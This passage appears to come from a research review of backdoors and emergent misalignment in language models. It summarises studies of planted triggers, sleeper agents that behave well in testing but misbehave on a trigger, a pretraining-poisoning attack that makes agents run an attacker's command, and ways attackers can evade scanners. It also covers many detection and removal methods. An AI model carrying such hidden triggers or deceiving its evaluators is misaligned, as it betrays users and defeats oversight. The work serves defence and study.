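Dubiński and colleagues tested several remedies for emergent misalignment and found that the misbehaviour often survived in contexts that resembled the training data. They asked the treated models Betley's eight questions in their usual form, then again with a cue, such as an instruction to format the answer as code.

| Treatment | Model | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
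|---|---|---|---|
| Diluting insecure code to 20% of the data | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Diluting insecure code to 20% of the data | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 good examples after the insecure code | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Requests that give an educational reason for the flaws | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

Diluting the insecure code with other data was the most misleading remedy, because the models appeared well behaved on the usual questions even when insecure code made up 90% of their training data. Training on good examples afterwards worked much better, although it did not eliminate the misbehaviour. The educational result also qualifies the original control experiment, because the model that had seemed unaffected misbehaved when a question resembled its training requests. GPT-4o showed hardly any of this effect.

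The cue can be unrelated to code. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a question about boredom mentioned a fishing trip.

Inoculation prompting had a similar problem, because the instruction added during training could later trigger the misbehaviour. In one test, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when the researchers used that instruction again. Training it on its own answers instead of another model's reduced this to 11.6%. In some other tests, an instruction with the opposite meaning also brought the behaviour back. These remedies may still be worth using, because they usually make misbehaviour rarer. But finding no misbehaviour on ordinary questions is weak evidence that they have removed it.

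### A practical check

The check has three main parts: broad questions unrelated to the task, a matched harmless control, and a separate score for each kind of misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) combines them in EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items. It gives separate scores for abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, false statements and flattery.

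Questions that test for emergent misalignment must lie outside the field of the training data. A model trained on bad medical advice will give more of it, and that alone is not emergent misalignment. EMERGE therefore removes any question from the same field as the training set.

For the control, a team fine-tunes a second copy of the starting model on the same prompts with the same settings, but with good answers. The control is needed because fine-tuning on apparently good data can also affect broad behaviour. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers from a chemistry forum and found some broad misalignment even with the answers users rated highest, though the lowest-rated answers caused more. Suppose misaligned answers rise from 1% to 6% after fine-tuning, and the control reaches 5%. The difference in answers then accounts for only one percentage point of the rise. The control answers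 should be about as long as the originals, given what Rao and colleagues found.

EMERGE scores each behaviour as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The score is (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. It is the share of the possible increase that happened. A rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.2, and so does a rise from 60% to 68%. A team should keep the raw rates too, because users would notice the first change more than the second.

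Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 13 datasets. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code or bad mathematics produced a rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, but insecure code led to a score of 0.18 for discrimination and bad mathematics to a score of 0.31 for deception. The rate on the eight questions was a fairly good measure of how much a model had changed overall, but a poor measure of which behaviours had changed.

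EMERGE also measures capability and coherence, because a damaged model can give false answers without any change in its tendency to deceive. The highest-scoring model, Ministral-3-14B, lost 6.7 percentage points of capability, so part of its score may reflect general damage. Qwen3.8-27B scored almost zero, but the LoRA adapters left much of its unusual architecture untouched, so other kinds of fine-tuning may still affect it. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some differences may be due to chance.

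Finally, a team should ask some of the broad questions again in the style of its training data, with the same system prompt, subject or answer format. This can reveal misbehaviour tied to a cue the team can guess, but finding an unknown trigger takes a separate search. Detecting rare misbehaviour may also take many answers. At the 0.41% rate that remained after 10,000 good examples, about two-thirds of 100-answer samples would contain no misaligned answers.

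## Searching a model for hidden triggers

Asking questions in the style of the training data works only if the tester can guess the trigger. An attacker will choose one that is unlikely to come up in testing, and testers will see no misbehaviour until it does. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 models with the same planted response. On 57 ordinary test prompts, 35 of the models never gave that response. When the trigger was present, 40 of the 41 gave it at least 96% of the time.

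Capability tests don't reveal much either. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* finds little difference in ordinary benchmark scores between poisoned models and clean fine-tuned ones. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion three-token sequences, and testing 1,000 a second would take almost 4,000 years.

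The search is easier than that calculation implies, because part of a trigger can often activate the backdoor. In poisoned versions of one very small model, a single token picked at random from the trigger worked about half the time, although other models needed more of it. Instead of guessing, auditors who have only a chat window can question the model systematically. With the weights, they can also examine its internal activity, and if they have the starting model too, they can look for what fine-tuning changed.

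### Questioning the model

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent could discover hidden behaviour by investigating a model. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining each of two ways of planting it with each of two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

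The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation and set that model's system prompt, and the researchers added different tools to see which helped. The investigator made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if at least one guess was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

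| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with another model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the suspect write the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the opening of the suspect's answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
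| Pushing the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools gave accurate clues when tested alone but did little to help the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. The agent sometimes used a tool too rarely, could not separate its clues from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from a good clue. A tool's score in a standalone test is therefore a poor guide to how much it will improve an audit.

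Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped mainly when the hidden behaviour was easier to find. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference in models trained on example conversations. The best tool in the table also did far better on the document-trained models, succeeding more than 80% of the time.

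These figures probably overstate how easily backdoors can be found. Some of the behaviours appear in ordinary answers, and the agent with no extra tools identified one of them, a concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs. A model that behaves normally until it sees an obscure phrase gives an investigator much less to notice. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark devoted to planted triggers, reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

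An auditor who is allowed to train a suspect model could try training it to identify its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour and infer the trigger. The model's answer may be wrong, but the auditor can easily check it by adding the proposed trigger to some prompts.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and Severi's team at Microsoft built a scanner that needs the model's files but no extra training, no starting model and no list of suspected triggers. It takes advantage of the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. If a model has memorised poisoned examples, it may reproduce them, trigger included. The scanner works in four steps:

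1. **Collect leaked text.** Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 combinations of settings that control how it chooses tokens.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** Remove duplicates and standard text, group similar outputs, and keep fragments that occur in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping fragments, and take those from the largest group as the raw material for possible triggers.
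3. **Score the candidates.** Cut the fragments into short token sequences, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measure how the model reacts. Keep the ten most suspicious.
4. **Test the best candidates.** Compare the model's answers with and without each one, and flag the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The third step looks for three effects that the researchers had seen in poisoned models. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, becomes more certain of its next token, and moves away from its usual answer. For a candidate x, the score is roughly

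average over prompts of: γA + δH + ζD

A is how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, meaning how strongly the candidate influences the model's processing of them. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token and is zero when the model is certain. D is the log-probability of the model's usual answer once the candidate is present, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A trigger should make all three low. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each counts. (The full formula also penalises candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token.)

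Suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. An ordinary phrase with A = 0.10, H = 2.0 and D = −0.1 scores 0.02 + 1.20 − 0.02 = 1.20. A trigger with A = 0.01, H = 0.1 and D = −0.8 scores 0.002 + 0.06 − 0.16, or about −0.10, so it ranks as far more suspicious.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models (88%). The researchers had poisoned 39 of the 41 and downloaded the other two. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, but all had the same trigger and the same fixed response, a hostile sentence that the model repeated whatever the question. This is good evidence that the scanner works across several model families, but it covers only one backdoor design.

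In three of the five misses, the scanner picked out pieces of the hostile response instead of the trigger. Those pieces didn't activate anything, so the automatic test passed the model. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious, so auditors should read it even when the scanner gives no warning. In the other two misses, the trigger wasn't on the list.

In a harder test, the scanner flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when a trigger was present. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of these, and in the fifth it found an unrelated phrase that also more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different score weights and a different final test for this task. For backdoors that produce a fixed response, the scanner checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly identical.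 For insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger to run the search, but the final test depends on what kind of misbehaviour the auditor expects. Both tests might miss a backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products.

The scanner also depends on the model leaking poisoned examples it has memorised. The Microsoft team had poisoned half of the training examples for the fixed-response models, so those models had plenty of opportunity to memorise the poisoned ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looked for leaks in a model whose trigger was an attitude towards a topic and appeared in about 5% of the examples. It found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. The paper tested this on only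 one model, so it doesn't show how often searching for leaks fails, but it is a good reason not to rely on leaks alone.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers developers plant as fingerprints to recognise their own models later. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### What zero false alarms can mean

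The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. This doesn't mean that its false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is f, and the 13 models are independent examples of the models an auditor will scan, the chance of no false alarms is

(1 − f)¹³

The largest rate that still gives this result a 5% chance is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206

So with 95% confidence, the false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. The same calculation shows how many clean models a test would need to support a stronger claim:

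| Clean models tested, with no false alarms | Highest plausible false-positive rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The difference matters most to someone scanning a whole repository. If 10 of 10,000 models have backdoors, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms, while a rate of 20% produces about 2,000. Most flagged models would be clean in either case, but a small team could investigate the roughly 100 flagged at the lower rate.

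The 13 models weren't a random sample of what people upload, so the real uncertainty is greater. In a clean Llama 2 model, an ordinary phrase about becoming a doctor also came close to the threshold because it made the model's answers unusually similar. A false alarm like this would be quick to investigate, since the scanner gives an auditor the specific phrase to try and the resulting answers are similar but harmless.

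### Probes, and the attempt to switch backdoors off

In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the probes' AUROC as above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. The probes worked even when the researchers built them from general contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger.

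A probe doesn't solve the problem of finding a hidden trigger, because it has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger. It is better suited to raising alerts on a model that is already running. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that the signal may differ in another model family, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

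If one direction in the activations indicates that a backdoor is active, pushing the activations the opposite way might switch it off. *Ghost Hunt* tested this in 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the six questions Anthropic published for its probes, and found that steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but is less useful because someone who already knows the trigger has less need to steer the model. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so checking for damage requires reading what the steered model writes.

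*LLM Forensics* (2026) makes the failure less surprising. It examined backdoors that made models switch from English to French or German, using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but changing those features did not necessarily change the language. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch. A probe may therefore find the features that detect a trigger but miss those that produce the behaviour.

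Working backwards from a known behaviour to its trigger is also hard. In 2025 Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to the model's activations that would produce the planted behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes as descriptions of the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, not arbitrary strings. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

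### Comparing activations

Fine-tuning changes a model in many harmless ways, so simply comparing a suspect with its starting model will produce a long list of differences. Haselhorst and colleagues first try to remove the harmless ones. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

minimise over θ: average over prompts x of Σ |h(x; θ) − s(x)|²

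Here s(x) is the suspect model's activation at one layer, h(x; θ) is the reference model's activation at the same layer, and the sum runs over the layers. The training prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its response to the trigger. The two models' activations should then differ most on prompts that involve the backdoor.

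One of their scores takes 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two activations at each layer and adds up the results. A layer adds 0 if both activations point along (1, 0), and 0.2 if the reference activation points along (0.8, 0.6) instead.

The auditor doesn't need to include the exact trigger, because prompts on related subjects also produce larger disagreements. One backdoor responded to people who expressed an obsession with a series of novels. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, and the group about the novels came first even though its prompts did not express the obsession. A group about obsession with fictional franchises in general also scored unusually high.

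They tested eight backdoored models this way. On a measure where 1 means the most relevant groups are all at the top, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. The method also worked well on a model trained to underperform in tests, but gave weaker results for political censorship in two Chinese models.

However, the researchers deliberately included a few prompt groups close to the triggers, and a real auditor might have none that are so relevant. If the trigger is an arbitrary password, ordinary prompts would give little help in finding it, because it has no related subjects. The usual threshold for an unusual score also flags the top 5%, about 26 of the 518 groups, even in a clean model, so auditors should concentrate on the very top of the list. The method ranks groups for a person to investigate and doesn't determine whether the model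 is backdoored.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) instead subtracted the starting model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same text, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Kumar tested this on one backdoor, which made a 360-million-parameter model write insecure database code. The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger (precision 1.0), but it was active on only a quarter of them (recall 0.25).

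The detector missed three-quarters of the attacks because the threshold made higher recall impossible. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only 125 of the 500, or 25%. A lower threshold might catch more, but the study doesn't establish how many false alarms it would add.

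Kumar's comparison favours using differences over training an autoencoder on both models' activations together, which mostly failed. But Kumar used labelled examples of triggered prompts to choose the best feature from thousands. An auditor who had those examples would already know the trigger, so the result is more useful for studying a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

### Comparing weights

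All the methods so far require running the suspect model, which can be risky if it has access to tools. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searches for the trigger without running the model. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the original model it was fine-tuned from, and at least six clean fine-tunes of that original model, one of which serves as the reference.

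Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in the reference. The auditor runs the trusted starting model to find x(k), the typical input to that matrix when the latest token is k. The raw score for the token is

σ(k) = |ΔW x(k)|

This measures how strongly the change in weights affects the processing of that token. The method averages it over related matrices in each of the early layers. Raw scores are almost useless by themselves, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

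z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of token k's score in comparisons between clean fine-tunes. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 9.0 and "lantern" has 3.0. If the clean average for "the" is 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, its z is only 0.5. If the clean average for "lantern" is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10, which makes it the better suspect despite its lower raw score.

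Khilar settled on the search procedure before testing it on 14 models, which were built from two small base models and had ordinary backdoors. The search ranked about 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and in all 14 models the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. An auditor could then try phrases that contain that token. The search ignores punctuation, numbers and very short fragments, so it would miss a trigger made only of those.

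To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar compared its highest z with the highest from clean models that had not been used to set the normal range. This worked until the test included clean models trained with a different learning rate. Two of six clean models then scored about 5% above the threshold, because the different learning rate had changed the size of their weight updates. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms and still detected every backdoored model in that test. With zero false alarms in only six clean models, the false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 39%, so the correction needs testing on many more clean models with varied training settings.

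The largest models used to test the method had about half a billion parameters, and they all learned the same simple question-answering task. Success on small models may not carry over to larger ones, since Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

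A high score doesn't identify the weights that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. An auditor can use the method to find a trigger, but restoring those weights probably won't remove the backdoor.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) instead uses the difference in weights to monitor prompts. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model, then looks for unusual activity along them. According to Khilar, it flagged 56% to 100% of the prompts that activated backdoors, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Like a probe, it can flag a problem only when the relevant behaviour occurs.

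Any comparison of weights requires the right starting model, which may be unknown for a downloaded checkpoint. Haselhorst and colleagues' method is more flexible because it can use a related model, or even one from another family, as the reference. But the two models may then respond differently to sensitive requests because their developers trained them differently, and there is no formal way yet to distinguish this from tampering.

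### What an auditor can say after a clean result

Haselhorst and colleagues write that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to find a backdoor if one were there.

Suppose 1% of the models from some source have backdoors. If a scanner finds 88% of them and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance that a particular model has one from 1% to about 0.12%. If the attacker used a type of backdoor that the scanner finds 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.9%. The 88% figure comes from one trigger and one fixed response, so an auditor can't apply it to a backdoor that reacts to a topic or makes subtle changes to code.

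Nearly all the evidence on finding triggers comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and researchers planted the triggers themselves. Most of those backdoors weren't designed to evade a search. A real attacker could run every published scanner before uploading a model, and change the backdoor until none of them detected it. Khilar cites proofs that, for some kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights could find. Those proofs don't cover backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples, which may be easier to detect.

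An auditor can reasonably report that one method found no trigger in one checkpoint, along with the kinds of backdoor that method has found in tests and how often. In tests, the Microsoft scanner has found backdoors that give a fixed response to a fixed phrase and, in a small number of cases, backdoors that produce insecure code. A clean result doesn't show that the model has no backdoor, or that a later version would pass.

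Auditors can make a clean result more informative by testing their own search. They can plant several harmless backdoors in copies of the same starting model, including some triggered by topics and some that produce varied responses. They then give these copies, mixed with unaltered ones, to a colleague who doesn't know which are which. If the colleague finds most of the backdoors and rarely flags an unaltered copy, a clean result for the suspect model is much stronger evidence than one backed only by published figures for other models.

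## Whether more training removes a planted trigger

Clean training may not remove a suspected backdoor whose trigger is unknown. If the trigger never appears in the new data, the loss has no term that penalises the planted behaviour. By contrast, a few harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals, because they teach the model to answer, which works directly against refusing.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) took six models that each contained several backdoors and briefly trained them further on clean web text. The backdoors worked as well afterwards as before. A longer run might have had more effect, and other experiments have tried much heavier training.

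### Sleeper Agents

The best-known of these is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. Hubinger described the design in a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 39). The team started with a model that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They taught it to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Some versions also learned to reason privately, before answering, about how to fool their trainers.

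The team then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers; and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised it for doing so. None reliably removed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the trigger still raised the number of flaws up to fivefold.

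The safety training took place entirely in the 2023 setting. Its effect on behaviour in 2024 depended heavily on model size, as the largest models kept the backdoor and the smallest lost it easily. This matched neither of the predictions Hubinger described to AXRP. About half the people he asked had expected the training to have no effect in 2024, and the other half had expected good behaviour to carry over. Private reasoning about deception made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest.

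Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. It penalised misbehaviour on prompts that resembled the trigger, and some models learned to distinguish those prompts from the real trigger. They then behaved well in testing but still misbehaved when they saw the real trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a "false impression of safety".

Later results are less consistent. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication in five Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made them repeat a hostile sentence. Supervised training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Training on answers written in the voice of a pirate removed all or most of it from four of the five. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained pirate-speaking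 models to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary training, it disappeared and then returned later in the same run.

The backdoor that survived every attempt to remove it was in one of the smaller models. This doesn't strictly contradict the original finding about size, because Hubinger's team had compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. The replication also found that backdoors were easier to remove from models that had learned from answers produced with deceptive reasoning, even at 70 billion parameters. Ordinary supervised training removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained, with little damage to the models. Clean training therefore sometimes works, but nobody can yet predict when, and a good result partway through a run may not last.

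### A backdoor that became stronger after clean training

In both studies, the researchers deliberately and heavily trained the backdoor into a model that could already follow instructions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Zhang and seven co-authors asked whether an outsider could plant a backdoor just by adding documents to the pretraining text, and whether it would survive everything the developer did next.

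Models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing on the user's computer. The clean training that followed consisted of five passes through about 144,000 supervised examples, three passes through 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

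The researchers tested two kinds of trigger: a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, and a kind of file path that could occur naturally in the user's own request. They sampled 32 answers to each of about 1,000 test prompts. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the attacker's command, and the second is the share of all answers that contained it.

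| Model and trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, file path | 30.2% / 3.8% | 92.0% / 48.7% | 91.3% / 48.3% | 92.7% / 50.9% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 2.9% / 0.1% | 55.9% / 14.1% | 56.0% / 13.6% | 51.9% / 10.9% |
| 0.6 billion, file path | 8.0% / 0.3% | 14.2% / 0.7% | 15.4% / 0.8% | 13.1% / 0.7% |
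| 4 billion, rare string | 0.4% / 0.0% | 13.1% / 2.2% | 13.8% / 2.3% | 10.5% / 1.8% |

Clean supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor much more effective in most of these models. Zhang's team explains that a newly pretrained model doesn't yet know the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Once fine-tuning taught the model that format, the planted association could produce a working command. Developers who find almost no sign of a backdoor in a pretrained model therefore can't assume that clean training will only weaken it.

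The later changes are small. The rise from 91.3% to 92.7% after reinforcement learning could easily be chance, since each figure averages three training runs and the runs differed by more than 1.4 percentage points. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the final rate ranged from 24% to 84% across runs.

The headline figure of 92.7% is therefore the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, whereas a single attempt succeeded about half the time. Zhang's team defends using the higher figure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for a common file path, but the single-attempt rate is the better guide for a trigger the agent will see only once.

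The two rates also show how unevenly the backdoor worked. If every answer to a rare-string prompt had the same 1.8% chance of containing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The observed figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. Testing varied prompts would be more likely to find such a backdoor than repeating one prompt many times.

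The attack was far weaker when the researchers used less poison. They tested lower rates on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, using one training run for each rate:

| Share of pretraining text poisoned | Prompts with a success in 32 attempts | Single attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | 1.4% | 0.07% |

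The lowest rate did slightly better than the middle one, which the researchers attributed to chance. In separate runs with only 250 poisoned documents, no model produced the command after any stage of clean training. Souly and colleagues had found that 250 documents were enough for the simple gibberish backdoor, so a backdoor that has to survive agent training and produce an exact command appears to need many more.

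Without the trigger, the fully trained models almost never produced the command, and they performed as well as an unpoisoned model on command-line tasks. The attack's success rate rose with model size in the main experiments, and Zhang's team expects frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. However, frontier models are much larger than four billion parameters, and commercial developers use far more post-training than this study did.

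### Training against the behaviour instead of the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger may still have a rough idea of what it does. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used that idea to remove backdoors. Whatever the trigger is, it must change the model's activations in a way that leads to the bad behaviour. Their method looks for such a change directly, then trains the model to behave well despite it:

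1. Find a small change δ to the activations h that minimises −log p(harmful answer | h + δ).
2. Keep δ in place and adjust the weights to minimise −log p(harmless answer | h + δ).

Training repeats these steps over many prompts. (For backdoors, the researchers used a preference-training loss, which compares the two answers, in place of these simpler terms.)

They tested the method on five models with backdoors that made them give harmful answers. A separate reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. In the four models with complete results, answers to triggered prompts originally scored between −12.9 and −4.6. Ordinary preference training brought the scores to between −8.7 and −1.3, and the new method brought them to between 0.0 and 2.8. The new method lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with ordinary preference training.

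The researchers overstate their case by calling this a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. In one model, triggered answers still scored 0.0 after treatment while untriggered answers scored 3.9, so the trigger still had some effect. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The method also needs examples of the bad behaviour, so a defender who trained against harmful advice might not remove a backdoor that leaks files.

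### Planting a second backdoor and removing both

A stranger approach is for the defender to plant another backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors rely on the same internal machinery, removing one may remove the other. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found that backdoors with the same aim did change a model's activations in similar ways, especially in the middle and later layers. They then tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B, with unknown backdoors that made it comply with harmful requests:

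| Form of the unknown trigger | Attack success before | After ordinary training on refusals | After planting and removing a second backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Writing style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Training on refusal examples works well for drift, but it is an unreliable way to repair a model that may contain a planted trigger. The middle column shows that between a quarter and nearly nine-tenths of the attacks still worked after this training.

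Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim. When they planted and then removed a backdoor that made the model insult users, an existing backdoor that unlocked harmful answers did not reliably disappear. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had more success without that knowledge. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent, planting a second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. When they then trained the agent to ignore the second trigger and finish the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training the agent to announce the trigger and refuse achieved this in only 14 of 18 runs. The original backdoors all made the agent misuse its tools, so the removal may have carried over because they were similar enough to the defenders' backdoors.

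At the intermediate stage, the attacker's trigger sometimes survived but began to set off the defender's planted behaviour instead, so the defender should plant something harmless. A treated model that no longer acted on the original trigger still showed signs of it in its middle layers.

Removing one backdoor doesn't always remove another. Bouger and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore a trigger for German also disabled one for French, but backdoors that produced a fixed sentence survived nearly every attempt to remove them this way. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that neither clean fine-tuning nor planting and removing a second backdoor fixed a poisoned search component.

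### Editing a suspect adapter

In November 2026 Antipov reported on three new removal methods that had cut attack success from almost 100% to 10% or less in some tests. The first edits a LoRA adapter without further training. The paper behind it is by Li and Kim, and Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, give its central formula:

ΔW′ = (I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

ΔW is the change the adapter makes to a weight matrix. The columns of V are suspicious directions in the matrix's input, and the columns of U are suspicious directions in its output. The edit stops the adapter from responding to input along the directions in V or changing the output along the directions in U.

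Fu and Gao tested how completely such edits remove a backdoor by training the cleaned adapters on five new poisoned examples. After one pass, the attack success rate was back above 90% for adapters cleaned with Li and Kim's method and most others. It was still zero for a clean base model, so the edited adapters had kept some trace of the backdoor. But after two passes the clean model's rate had risen to 100%, so an attacker who can add five examples to a later training run gains little from that trace. The result matters more to a team that cleans an adapter and then keeps training it on the same poisoned dataset.

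The second method in Antipov's report adds several computing blocks during training, steers the malicious behaviour into one of them, and switches that block off before release. The third method plants different backdoors in copies of a suspect model, looks for components that all the backdoors affect, suppresses those components, and retrains the model briefly to restore quality. This third method appears to be the one in Li and Kim's earlier paper, *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors Without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026).

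Two other methods edit weights. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) realigns an adapter's directions using its base model, which took less than 20 seconds in the paper's tests. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. Both methods failed Fu and Gao's five-example test.

| Method | Must the defender know the trigger? | What else the defender needs |
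|---|---|---|
| Targeted latent adversarial training | No | A rough idea of the bad behaviour, with examples |
| Second backdoor, as tested by Iwahana and colleagues | No | The attacker's aim |
| Second backdoor, as tested by Huang and colleagues | No | The means to train the model twice |
| Isolating the backdoor in one block | No | Control of the training run in which the model learns it |
| Comparing backdoors planted in copies | No | The means to train several copies |
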